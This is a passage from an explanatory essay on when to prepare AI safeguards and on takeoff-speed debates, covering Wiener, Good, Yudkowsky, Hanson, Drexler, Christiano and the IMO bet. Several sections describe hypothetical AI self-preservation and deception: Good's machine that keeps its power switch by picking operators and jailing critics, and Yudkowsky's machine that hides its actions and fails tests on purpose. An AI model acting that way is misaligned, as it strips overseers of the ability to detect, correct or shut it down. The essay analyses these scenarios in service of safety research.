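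Delaying preparation matters most when the yearly chance of machine intelligence arriving is moderate. At 30% a year, the safeguards are almost never ready in time, no matter when people start. At 0.5%, a ten-year delay adds about five percentage points of risk, which some people would accept in return for better-informed work.

Suddenness matters if the plan is instead to wait for a clear sign that AI is near and start then. This works only if the warning time (from the sign to the arrival) is at least as long as the lead time (how long the safeguards take). Suppose the sign, rather than the machine, has a 2% chance of appearing each year, and the lead time is still ten years.

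| Warning time | If people wait for the sign | If people start now |
|---|---|---|
| 12 years | Ready two years early | Always ready in time |
| 8 years | Two years late, every time | Late with probability 4% |
| 3 years | Seven years late, every time | Late with probability 13% |
| None | Ten years late, every time | Late with probability 18% |

If AI will arrive abruptly, waiting for a sign is a bad plan even for someone who thinks it is a long way off. A compromise is to do part of the preparation now. If preparing took ten years and people did seven years' worth in advance, three years of warning would be enough.

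The weak point in this argument is the estimate that safeguards for machine intelligence would take ten years to develop. Nobody has ever finished a set of them, so nobody knows how long it takes. If it takes only two years, the case for hurrying is much weaker.

### No weaker machines to learn from

The sudden arrival that Solomonoff warned of in 1967 would give engineers little practice as well as little warning. Engineers usually learn to make a machine safe by watching earlier versions fail, and here there would be no earlier versions they could learn much from.

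An abrupt arrival makes preparation more necessary but also less productive. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out a research programme for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argued for starting as soon as possible. But they accepted that most of the work of making a smarter-than-human system safe is difficult or impossible to begin without a working design for one.

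Even without a machine to study, people can look for problems that almost any capable machine would have. Solomonoff did this when he described the ambitious subordinate, at a time when no machine could fail on purpose.

If machine intelligence arrives gradually, people can test safeguards on weaker machines and need less theory. Somebody still has to run those tests while the weaker machines are around, so a gradual arrival does not justify doing nothing. Not every lesson will carry over to far more capable machines.

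### Wiener's machines that outrun correction

Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in *Science*, argued for care because of how fast machines work, rather than how fast they arrive.

1. Machines can do things that their designers did not foresee. Draughts programs that learn could beat the people who programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.
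2. People may eventually be able to understand everything such a machine does, but perhaps not until long after it has finished.
3. People control a machine by seeing what it does and reacting. If they find out too late, being able to stop it is no help.
4. So before they start a machine that they can't interrupt in time, they should be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a nervous disease in which a patient with good muscles may still fall over because he can't sense the position of his body. Wiener also described a bottle factory that runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

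The faster a process runs, the more harm the same delay in reacting can do. If a hypothetical factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and the owner hears about a fall in demand after 30 days, he has 300,000 bottles he can't sell. If the factory were ten times as fast, the same delay would leave him with 3 million.

This argument doesn't require machines to be more intelligent than people. Wiener thought that for a long time the brain would remain better than the machine at some level of thinking.

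The factory is easy to fix with a switch that stops the line when the warehouse is full. The switch acts as fast as the machine does, but it is there only because somebody foresaw the failure. Wiener's other example is harder to fix. He expected people to use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the expense of national survival.

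Wiener argued that people should settle a machine's purpose before they switch it on. This is a reason to start years ahead only if stating the purpose correctly takes years. Wiener had some grounds for thinking it was hard. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he wrote in a 1949 draft for The New York Times that machines would do what people asked for and not what they ought to ask for. He later retold stories of genies and magic charms that grant wishes literally, with horrible results, but these stories don't show how long the problem takes to solve.

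Arthur Samuel, whose draughts program was one of Wiener's best examples, replied in Science that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of the reply. "A machine is not a genie," Samuel wrote. He argued that it has no will, that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down.

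Most of this objection misses the point, because a machine doesn't need a will of its own to do harm. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Wiener also used, the broom has no will either, yet it nearly drowns the boy because he told it to fetch water and can't tell it to stop. Intentions that "follow from" the programmer's own can cause this kind of harm, since a machine ordered to make as many bottles as possible has in effect been ordered to use up all the glass.

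Samuel's reply is stronger against Wiener's comparison of intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters. Wiener wrote that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. But a slave has wishes of his own, and Wiener did not explain where a machine would get them.

Wiener and Samuel were closer in their views than they sounded. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness", a fault in people. Samuel (1981), looking back after Wiener's death, complained that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for human failings. He still called Wiener's later warnings an almost paranoid obsession and his fears "largely unjustified".

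In the same comments, however, Samuel admitted that computers had gone well beyond what Wiener expected in the early 1950s, and that this would have worried Wiener even more. Twenty-one years without a disaster counted against any danger that was close in 1960, but gave little evidence about machines that nobody had built by 1981.

### Good's small chance of something enormous

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) repeated his prediction of an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he argued that even if the machine was unlikely to arrive soon, the repercussions would be "so enormous, good or bad" that it was not too early to consider the possibility. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980.

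Suppose the machine had a 1% chance of arriving within ten years, and thorough discussion would lower the chance of a catastrophe after its arrival from 20% to 19%. The discussion would then have a 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000, chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would have killed all 3.7 billion people in the world, that chance is worth as much as saving 370,000 lives for certain, and an association costs very little by comparison.

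This only works if the discussion does some good. If it leaves the 20% unchanged, the product is zero however large the stakes are. The first number needs support too, since anyone can describe a terrible disaster and assign it a 1% chance. Good had an argument for his, and in 1965 he had published an estimate that the machine was more likely than not to arrive within the century. The multiplication also compares discussion only with no discussion, not discussion in 1970 with discussion in 1990.

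Some people had suggested that if an ultraintelligent machine tried to take over, its operators could cut the power. By thinking about the problem early, Good identified ways the machine might prevent this. It could recommend its own operators, and advise paying them well and choosing older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could also have its critics ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and eventually imprisoned.

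He concluded that people must watch the machine's motivation and not rely on the switch. He assumes in his story that the machine wants to stay on, but his point about timing is good. Each early step would look like sensible management, and people might lose the ability to use the switch before they saw any reason to.

The thorough discussion did not happen by 1980. For the rest of the 1970s, Muehlhauser's timeline has separate entries for only one article and one novel. The novel is about a program that spreads through computer networks and fakes its own death. No ultraintelligent machine arrived either, so the neglect did no visible harm, but that doesn't show it was wise, since an event with a 1% chance usually doesn't happen.

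In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord makes a similar argument with much larger probabilities. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. By transformative AI he means, loosely, AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He compares a government minister who picks a comfortable date from that range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

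Ord said in an interview with Wiblin (2026) that self-improving AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion and that human-level AI could easily be more than ten years off. He still wants governments, universities and civil society to do more to guard against an early arrival. His argument relies on a 10% chance that transformative AI comes within three years, which is much higher than the tiny probabilities in Good's argument.

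### Why there may be no agreed sign

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued against waiting until everyone recognises that it is time to prepare, because he expected no such moment to come before AGI itself.

Yudkowsky started from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of eight groups of three students, five never reported it, even when they were coughing. A student alone reacted 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look frightened, so people act calm while they check how the others are reacting, and the others are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it lets everyone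 leave without embarrassment.

Yudkowsky expects many signs of progress before AGI arrives, but no clear warning that it is close. One reason is that even inventors misjudge how close they are to succeeding. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. People outside the leading project know less than its members do, so they are likely to be even more surprised.

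Yudkowsky picked these cases because the forecasts were wrong. To find out how often experts miss an approaching invention, someone would have to count the correct forecasts too. Fermi's 90% confidence also left a 10% chance that he was wrong, and he continued the research.

Yudkowsky has better evidence that forecasts about AI in particular had little basis. At a conference, he asked a panel of leading researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure nobody could do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers. One was a robot that puts away dishes without breaking any. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. The best score had recently been 50% to 60%. Within 44 days of the conference, a paper reported a score of 70%.

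He also cited a survey of 352 researchers. Those asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance within 121 years. A randomly chosen group, asked instead about every task, gave a 50% chance within 44 years. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 77-year gap suggests that many of the answers were guesses.

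Grace (2021), writing for AI Impacts, agreed that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but denied that they need an alarm to overcome it. Real fire alarms often fail to overcome that fear. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors stayed put despite both smoke and a ringing alarm. Grace thinks alarms mostly work by waking people up, making an unbearable noise, or signaling that someone in authority will be annoyed if nobody leaves.

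According to Grace, concern about a danger usually grows in small steps. A few people notice something and look into it, others join them, and worrying becomes less embarrassing. Biologists' worries about recombinant DNA (genetic material joined in the laboratory) began with a handful of people and led to the Asilomar conference. Concern about the ozone layer was already growing when the US National Academy of Sciences backed the science in 1976, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible.

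Events since 2017 fit parts of both accounts. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as feats that people had proposed as signs that AGI was imminent. AI has now managed them all, but there is still no wide agreement that AGI is close. Ord's survey of forecasts shows that experts still disagree by decades in 2026. Even without an agreed signal, though, people did respond to the evidence. Within a five-year period, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus went from AGI being about fifty years away to about five.

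Whether that is good enough depends on how much warning there is. The dangers in Grace's examples developed slowly enough to allow years of argument. If AI arrives abruptly, there may be very little to argue about beforehand. Her account gives good reason for hope if AI arrives gradually, but much less if it arrives suddenly, as Solomonoff expected.

Grace made another point that is easier to act on, which is that people build fire alarms. They decide in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everyone must do when it rings. A company or a government could likewise decide in advance which AI developments should trigger a response and what that response should be, without waiting for an event that convinces the whole world.

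### The case for leaving it until later

The most damaging objection to early work is that it may aim at the wrong kind of machine. Soares and Fallenstein's own effort to develop a theory of how an ideal reasoner should behave is a fair test of this objection. Solomonoff's method of prediction, for instance, treats the predictor as outside the world it observes, but a real machine is part of that world and might interfere with its own inputs. Soares and Fallenstein asked what the correct method would be for such a machine.

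Companies later built very capable language models without a theory of ideal reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein had warned that this might happen, and doubted that people could make the resulting systems safe. So the success of language models doesn't refute them, but it does mean that the machines people most need to understand are not ideal reasoners.

Some of their problems still apply even though the design has changed. For example, they asked how to build a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button, but doesn't try to prevent or cause the press. That question is relevant to anything that pursues goals.

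They also gave an example of theory that came first and proved useful. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal method that searches a tree of possible moves and replies. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were supposed to approximate. With Hall's steam engines, the theory came later, so history doesn't settle which order to expect.

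A related objection is that people who work on the problem later will know more and have better tools. Yudkowsky estimated in 2017 that one graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. He was warning that AGI might be closer than it felt, but safety researchers also benefit from better tools.

Suppose a safety project would take one researcher ten years with today's tools, and that new tools double the researcher's speed every three years. Someone who starts now and adopts the new tools as they come finishes in 5.2 years. Someone who waits five years finishes 7.4 years from now, after only 2.4 years of work. Waiting saves more than half the labour but delays the result by over two years. That is a good trade if researchers are scarce and there is plenty of time, but a bad one if machine intelligence might arrive in year six.

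Other people think that nearer problems deserve the effort. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Attention given to one danger is indeed not available for another, but overpopulation on Mars would come with plenty of warning. A colony of a thousand people that grew by 3% a year would need more than 230 years to reach a million, and anyone could count the colonists. Ng's comparison therefore assumes the point in dispute, that the warning time for AI is much longer than the lead time needed to prepare.

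According to Yudkowsky, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the arrival of AI to that of an alien spaceship. Russell's point was that if astronomers saw a spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. The comparison assumes that the arrival is certain and its date is known, but neither is true of AI.

In a 1982 paper that Muehlhauser quotes, Good observed that philosophers had not solved the problems of ethics in 2,500 years. He said only that nobody could rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it for the answers, so people might not have to solve these problems before designing an ethical machine.

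Handing the research to a machine would shorten the lead time if it worked, since the machine might do decades of research in months. Soares and Fallenstein accept that people can hand over some of the work. A machine with poor eyesight could still help to improve computer vision, because writing good code doesn't require good eyesight. But they would not ask a machine that has reasons to deceive people to work out how to prevent such deception. People also need to understand a question well enough to ask it properly, and in ethics they have no agreed way to recognise the right answer.

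This suggests a more modest goal for early work. Before the first capable machine arrives, people need only enough safeguards to trust its help with the rest.

### Which work to do first

Some early work also depends less on predicting the future correctly. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) asked which work on existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future, gains from an early start. He thought people are "nearsighted" about time. The further away a danger is, the less clearly they can see what form it will take, so they may work on the wrong danger or on the wrong part of the right one. This is a reason to leave detailed research until later.

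Ord found four things that favour starting early:

- **Changing course.** If a whole field is heading in the wrong direction, it wastes less effort the sooner somebody notices.
- **Improving skills and organisations.** A researcher who trains early has more years in which to use the training.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting other people might produce a hundred hours of their work later.
- **Work that has to go in order.** Builders can't start the second floor of a skyscraper before the first, and some research may be like that. Extra people can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this one.

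He guessed that detailed research in 2014 might easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much as if it were done later. If these rough guesses were even nearly right, the type of early work mattered far more than the amount.

But recruiting also takes time. If machine intelligence has a 2% chance of arriving each year, a team that starts a ten-year project now has an 18% chance of finishing too late. If the team recruits for four years and then needs only four more to do the work, the chance falls to 15%. If it recruits for ten years and then needs two, the chance rises to 22%. Recruiting first is a good idea only if it is quick and the research doesn't have to be done in a fixed order.

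Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He recommended about ten years of work on direction, skills and growth, followed by more research on specific dangers. Those ten years ended in 2024, so by his schedule it is now time for direct research. In *Broad Timelines* he still supports some slow projects, such as training students and founding new fields, because they would be very useful if AI came late.

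### Acting on a forecast

An AI company could write an alarm of the kind Grace describes into its safety policy, such as a threshold for how much AI has accelerated progress. The company could count the threshold as met only when it observes a large enough speed-up, or as soon as it expects one.

Companies have more time to prepare if they act on forecasts as well as measurements. Suppose a safeguard against runaway AI research takes a year to put in place. A company that acts on a good forecast can have the safeguard ready when the acceleration starts, while one that waits to measure the acceleration will go through a year of it without the safeguard.

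The disadvantage is that expectations are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. If a company can declare the threshold met because of what it expects, it can also decline to do so because it expects little. The alarm would also depend on one company's judgement about its own models, which is very different from the shared sign that Yudkowsky says will never come.

A law could also create some warning time, for example by making the leading companies wait 90 days before they let a much stronger model help build the next one.

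Ninety days is about a fortieth of the ten-year lead time in the earlier examples. Even if the rule applied to four models in a row, the waits would add up to only about a year. That is enough time to run tests people have already designed and act on the results, but much too short to invent safeguards from nothing. The wait would therefore help most if people had done the slow work before it began.

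## The debate over a sudden jump or fast continuous growth

Safeguards are easier to develop if weaker machines come first and people can practise on them. Since 2008 a few researchers have argued at length about whether that will happen. Nearly all of them expect AI to change the world quickly by ordinary standards. They disagree about whether a single project could get far ahead of all the others, and about how much weaker machines will have changed the world before a decisive one appears.

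### One project or a whole economy

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky argued that one project could go from unimportant to far ahead of the rest of the world in weeks or even hours.

1. Intelligence may depend on a few deep insights, so a small team could be the first to put them together.
2. Once the team's machine can improve its own design, each gain helps it find the next, and it no longer has to wait for people.
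3. Other teams can't simply borrow these gains, because their programs work differently inside.
4. The leader therefore pulls further ahead until nobody can catch up.

Hanson expected that if intelligent machines sped up progress, they would do so for many firms at once. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the dispute, compares the process he had in mind to the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. He thought an intelligent machine would need a great deal of knowledge as well as a clever design, and that no single team could collect it all quickly. He also expected a team that buys, sells and copies useful parts to beat one that makes everything itself.

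In an article for IEEE Spectrum that year, Hanson suggested that intelligent machines might make the world economy double every week to every month, instead of every 15 years or so. The dispute was mostly about whether the growth would happen in one place, rather than whether it would be fast.

Hanson's best reply to the idea of a runaway project was the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who planned in the 1960s for his team to use its own computer tools to build better tools. The tools were excellent, but the team did not pull away from the rest of the world. Yudkowsky answered that the loop of self-improvement was never complete because better tools had not improved the engineers' brains. He argued that a machine that redesigned itself would be improving the part that does the thinking.

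Yudkowsky's best reply to the argument from trade was that people can trade only what others can use. A company can buy a rival's engine, but people can't buy an idea from a rival's brain and install it in their own. How far this applies to AI depends on how similar the competing programs are.

The two sides also need to agree on what it means to be far ahead. A project with a six-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as the next if every project's ability doubles once a year, and about 67 million times as capable if it doubles once a week. Growth is still continuous in the second case, and the leader grows no faster than anyone else. Hanson's answer works only if copying speeds up too. If ability doubled weekly but rivals could copy each improvement within a week, the leader would be only twice as capable as they are.

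By 2021 Yudkowsky thought events had settled much of this. In conversations that September, he and Christiano disagreed about AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat a leading Go champion in 2016, and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky said that these and GPT-3 had refuted Hanson's expectation of smooth progress by specialised systems. He added that events from 2015 to 2020 had gone further against Hanson than Yudkowsky himself had expected, which he counted as his own mistake.

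Yudkowsky has a good case on specialisation, since GPT-3 learned many subjects without a separate team writing a program for each. But Hanson was right that such a machine would need an enormous amount of knowledge, which GPT-3 got from text that millions of people had written. No AI project had yet improved itself so fast that the others stopped mattering, which was Yudkowsky's main prediction.

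### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned the assumption of Hanson's opponents that advanced AI would be a single agent. He expected it to come as a growing collection of services, such as translating documents, designing circuits or checking proofs, each with a limited task and limited time and computing power.

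The feedback that Good described still occurs, but across the whole research process. Developing an AI system consists of tasks like collecting data, proposing designs, training and testing. People automate these tasks one by one, and each automated task makes the next service cheaper to develop. Eventually, developing new services becomes a service too, and customers can order a new service for almost any job. No program in this process needs the goal of improving itself. A program that designs circuits, for example, can help make better chips for AI without having that goal.

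This makes the arrival of AI much harder to date. For example, developing a new service might take a year at first, with the time halving every year.

| Job | Time to train a person | When a new service takes less time than that |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Six years | From the start |
| Office clerk | One month | After four years |
| Waiter | One day | After nine years |

The waiter's row ignores the problem of building a robot. Even so, the machines don't go from weak to very capable in any single year, and people in different trades would name different years for the arrival of AI. Takeoff can still be fast, because the time to develop a service falls from a year to less than a day in nine years.

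The most obvious objection is that a single agent might be more useful. A company with a six-month project may not want to split it into hundreds of bounded jobs and pass results between them. Drexler replied that services can handle long projects too, with one service drawing up plans, people choosing among them, and other services carrying out the steps. This arrangement works better for building a bridge than for a fast-moving fight, where stopping to ask people takes too long.

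A capable agent could still arrive suddenly under Drexler's model. If every part of one is already for sale as a service, somebody could put the parts together, which might take very little time. Drexler accepted that people could do this, but hoped that everyone else would by then have equally powerful services to defend themselves against it. His model makes it less likely that the first powerful AI will be an agent out of control, but doesn't rule out a dangerous one later.

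Language models only partly fit Drexler's description. The same model can translate, write code and answer legal questions, so the services are not the separate programs he described. But companies do use copies of one model for many limited jobs, and they have automated AI research a piece at a time.

### How fast "slow" is

Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* gave the dispute a definition that was testable in principle. He predicted a slow takeoff, meaning that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

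World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one requires 100%. Suppose annual growth rises from 3% to 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and then 100% over five years. Output would rise from 100 to 257 in the first four of those years and to 515 in the fifth. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, because output more than doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Yet those four years bring as much growth as 32 years at 3%.

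In a fast takeoff, as Christiano described it, economic growth might go from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through intermediate rates such as 30%. At 3,000% a year, output doubles about every ten and a half weeks.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* raises the possibility that output jumps late even if AI improves gradually. A commenter replied with a simple model in which machines do the same work as people, so world output is human output plus machine output. The table extends this example, assuming that human output grows by 3% a year and machine output multiplies by a constant factor each year.

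| Machine output multiplies each year by | Machine output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of world output over the four years before | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.9 times human output | 3.1-fold | Slow |
| 3 | About equal to human output | 2.2-fold | Slow |
| 5 | A third of human output | 1.5-fold | Fast |
| 10 | An eighth of human output | 1.3-fold | Fast |

The dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is a little above threefold growth a year. In every row, machine output grows smoothly, with no sudden discovery. So takeoff can be fast in Christiano's sense without a discontinuity, and evidence that AI improves smoothly doesn't by itself show that takeoff will be slow, because that also depends on the growth rate.

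The model also favors a slow takeoff by assuming that machines add to output as soon as they can do any task. If a job has ten steps and people must still do the tenth, machines that master the other nine may raise output much less than this assumption implies.

Economic slumps can also complicate the definition. For AI Impacts, Kokotajlo searched economic history for times when output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The 300 years after 1300 almost qualify, because output doubled in those years but not over the 1,200 years before them. However, output had already doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, so the case technically fails. Output shrank between 1100 and 1300, which made the later growth look more sudden.

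A smooth takeoff can also leave little time to react. In a model published by Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson guessed that AI able to do all tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. (Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.) With rising investment and AI doing a growing share of the research, the median simulation makes that increase in three years, with effective compute doubling about every 12 weeks. If safeguards took ten years to develop, as in the earlier examples, people who waited to start until AI could do 20% of all tasks would finish seven years too late.

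### Why a weaker version should come first

Christiano's main argument for a slow takeoff has only a few steps.

1. A weaker version of a machine is usually easier to build than the machine itself.
2. A slightly weaker version of an extremely powerful AI would be nearly as useful.
3. People will build it as soon as it pays, because they want the profit or the military advantage.
4. So before anyone has an extremely powerful AI, the world will already be changing very fast.

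He explained the third step in terms of money. If someone can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, it should have been profitable six months earlier for someone to raise $5 billion and train one that could only transform it. The earlier investor would make enormous profits for those six months, and the $10 billion AI would have competitors when it arrived.

The argument allows for an intelligence explosion. In the 2021 conversations, Christiano imagined an AI system that makes AI research as a whole twice as fast. Research might double in speed again after six months, and then again after three. If the intervals kept halving, all the remaining doublings would fit within a year of the first. Unlike Yudkowsky, he expects to see the early, slower part of this process. He argued that if some machine could transform itself in a day, then years earlier another could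 have done it in a month, and that earlier machine would have been the one to take off.

Yudkowsky answered that smooth progress in technology need not have smooth effects, citing the nuclear pile, Bitcoin and the step from chimpanzees to people. He also gave reasons why particular effects of AI might come late and all at once.

He thought regulation was one reason an AI would have little effect on the economy until it was clever enough to get around the rules. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay comes from getting permission to sell it, so a machine that designs one in an hour would change very little. He thought much the same was true of houses, aeroplanes and medicines. He therefore expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until a superintelligent machine suddenly killed everyone, with no year of rapid growth in between.

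Christiano answered that there was plenty to improve elsewhere, such as factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. Some governments might refuse to let people build these things faster, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would. His position seems the stronger one on ordinary economic growth, since rapid growth in one large country would soon noticeably raise world output. That still leaves the worry that an AI could do irreversible damage before it had raised output much.

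Yudkowsky's example of concealment is harder to dismiss. In it, a machine would like to act against its operators and is getting steadily better at hiding what it does. It does nothing while it can hide only 95% of the meaning of its actions, because the operators would notice the rest and shut it down. It acts once it can hide everything. Its skill grows smoothly, but its behaviour changes completely at one point, so operators who judge it by its behaviour get no warning. Testing the skill directly could still warn them, unless the machine failed the test on purpose, as Solomonoff's ambitious subordinate would.

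Yudkowsky also compared self-improvement to a chain reaction. If a million neutrons each produce an average of 0.999 new neutrons, about 45 are left after 10,000 generations, but with an average of 1.001 there are about 22 billion. Christiano had written that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it becomes great at it, and Yudkowsky argued that the mediocre stage could be extremely short.

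Still, the comparison depends on how long a generation lasts. In a nuclear pile, it lasts a small fraction of a second. If each generation of AI took a month, 10,000 of them would take more than 800 years. Christiano asked why AI should overtake human researchers only when it could double its own ability in ten seconds, and not earlier, when it took about a year to do so, the same time the researchers took. He compared Yudkowsky's view to predicting that human culture would be infinitely fast by the time it overtook biological evolution.

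Yudkowsky doubted that "as fast as the humans" meant anything precise. He asked exactly when in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and what the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress would measure. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls, or how quickly results improve on a fixed budget. These are reasonable measures of progress on known tasks. Yudkowsky agreed they would be interesting, but did not agree that they would show how close AI was to a general ability that no existing system had.

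### A new invention or a growing industry

Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the argument a few days later, mostly about Go. Before DeepMind's work, Go programs had gained roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Christiano estimated that DeepMind's strongest system was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. That gain would have taken 16 years at the earlier rate but took about five, which put DeepMind 11 years ahead of the trend. He thought faster hardware explained at least two of those years, and that games between versions of the same program exaggerated the gap. He had first put the lead at about five years but ended up at about ten, which he admitted was a lot more.

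Yudkowsky took the jump in Go as a sign of how AI progress works. Christiano thought it showed what happens when a large laboratory enters a field previously left to individual programmers. Nobody had spent much on Go, so the first team to do so could make large gains. He expected such jumps to become rarer as companies spent more, because well-funded teams would already have found the easy improvements. Yudkowsky suspected that people had chosen a measure in hindsight to make the result look predictable, but Christiano pointed out that his graph came from 2014.

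The two had different kinds of technology in mind. Christiano thought AI was becoming an industry like semiconductors or cars, in which many firms make many small improvements. Yudkowsky thought the decisive machine would be more like the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, a strange prototype built away from where most people were investing. Even if AI research had a trillion dollars in funding, he argued, the machine could still come from an unusual approach on which nobody had spent much. Christiano replied that aeroplanes mattered very little until people had made them much better, and by then they were an industry too. He accepted that nuclear weapons came closest to being an exception.

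This disagreement is more useful than the one about world output because people can check it before takeoff ends. If the most important AI systems keep coming from methods in which many companies have already invested heavily, that supports Christiano's view. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if a cheap system built on a neglected method suddenly outperformed everyone else's.

Christiano also named conditions under which he would expect something closer to a jump. One was an extremely fast rise in research spending, for example from $100 billion in all previous years combined to $1 trillion in a single year. Another was that people refused for a long time to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day changed their minds. He thought a hard takeoff was very likely in that case.

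### Looking for something to bet on

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events had surprised his opponents without saying beforehand what he himself expected. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, Christiano thought GPT-3 was already essentially the right technology and that people would steadily scale it up over the coming decades, while Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI and that the path to it was hard to predict. Christiano's view leads to many forecasts about the next few years and Yudkowsky's to very few, which partly explains the complaint.

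Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet about Codex, OpenAI's new program for writing code. Christiano guessed that its revenue would quickly reach a starting level below $10 million a year, then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers adopted it everywhere. He might have bet against Christiano's smooth curve, but they couldn't agree on how to measure jumpiness.

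World output was little better as a basis for a bet. Yudkowsky said that 10% growth in a year, if AI had clearly caused it, would look much more like Christiano's forecast than his own, though his view did not rule it out. He also wanted to exclude growth that was only a recovery from a pandemic year. If his main prediction came true, no one would be alive to collect on the bet.

In October Yudkowsky pointed to a result that he thought was slight evidence for Christiano's view. In November the two discussed EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little play. Yudkowsky thought that, if the reported results were true, EfficientZero flatly contradicted Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. Both cases show how hard it is to judge a dispute when the sides have not agreed on a test beforehand.

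### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on one test. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) required an AI built before the contest to do well enough for a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits. In an exchange in November 2021, Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

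Christiano made a separate forecast about the hardest problem. This would normally be problem 6, but he would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). He thought machines might solve hard-looking geometry problems without much insight. He also gave a rougher estimate for the lower medals.

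| Result | Christiano | Yudkowsky | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold in one of the four years | 8% | At least 16% | Yes, in 2025 |
| Solving the hardest problem | 4% | No forecast | Not by the gold-medal systems in 2025 |
| Bronze or silver | About 20% | No forecast | Silver standard in 2024, but over the time limit |

The 2024 result came from two Google DeepMind systems, which solved four problems and scored 28 of the 42 points. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computers needed two to three days. In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini model read that year's problems in ordinary English and solved five of them within the time limit (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). It scored 35 points, and the Olympiad's own coordinators marked its answers. OpenAI announced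 the same score for its own experimental model. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company as stressing that the model had not relied on a method made specially for such problems.

Neither model solved problem 6. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet on gold, and a question about it on the prediction site Manifold resolved to yes.

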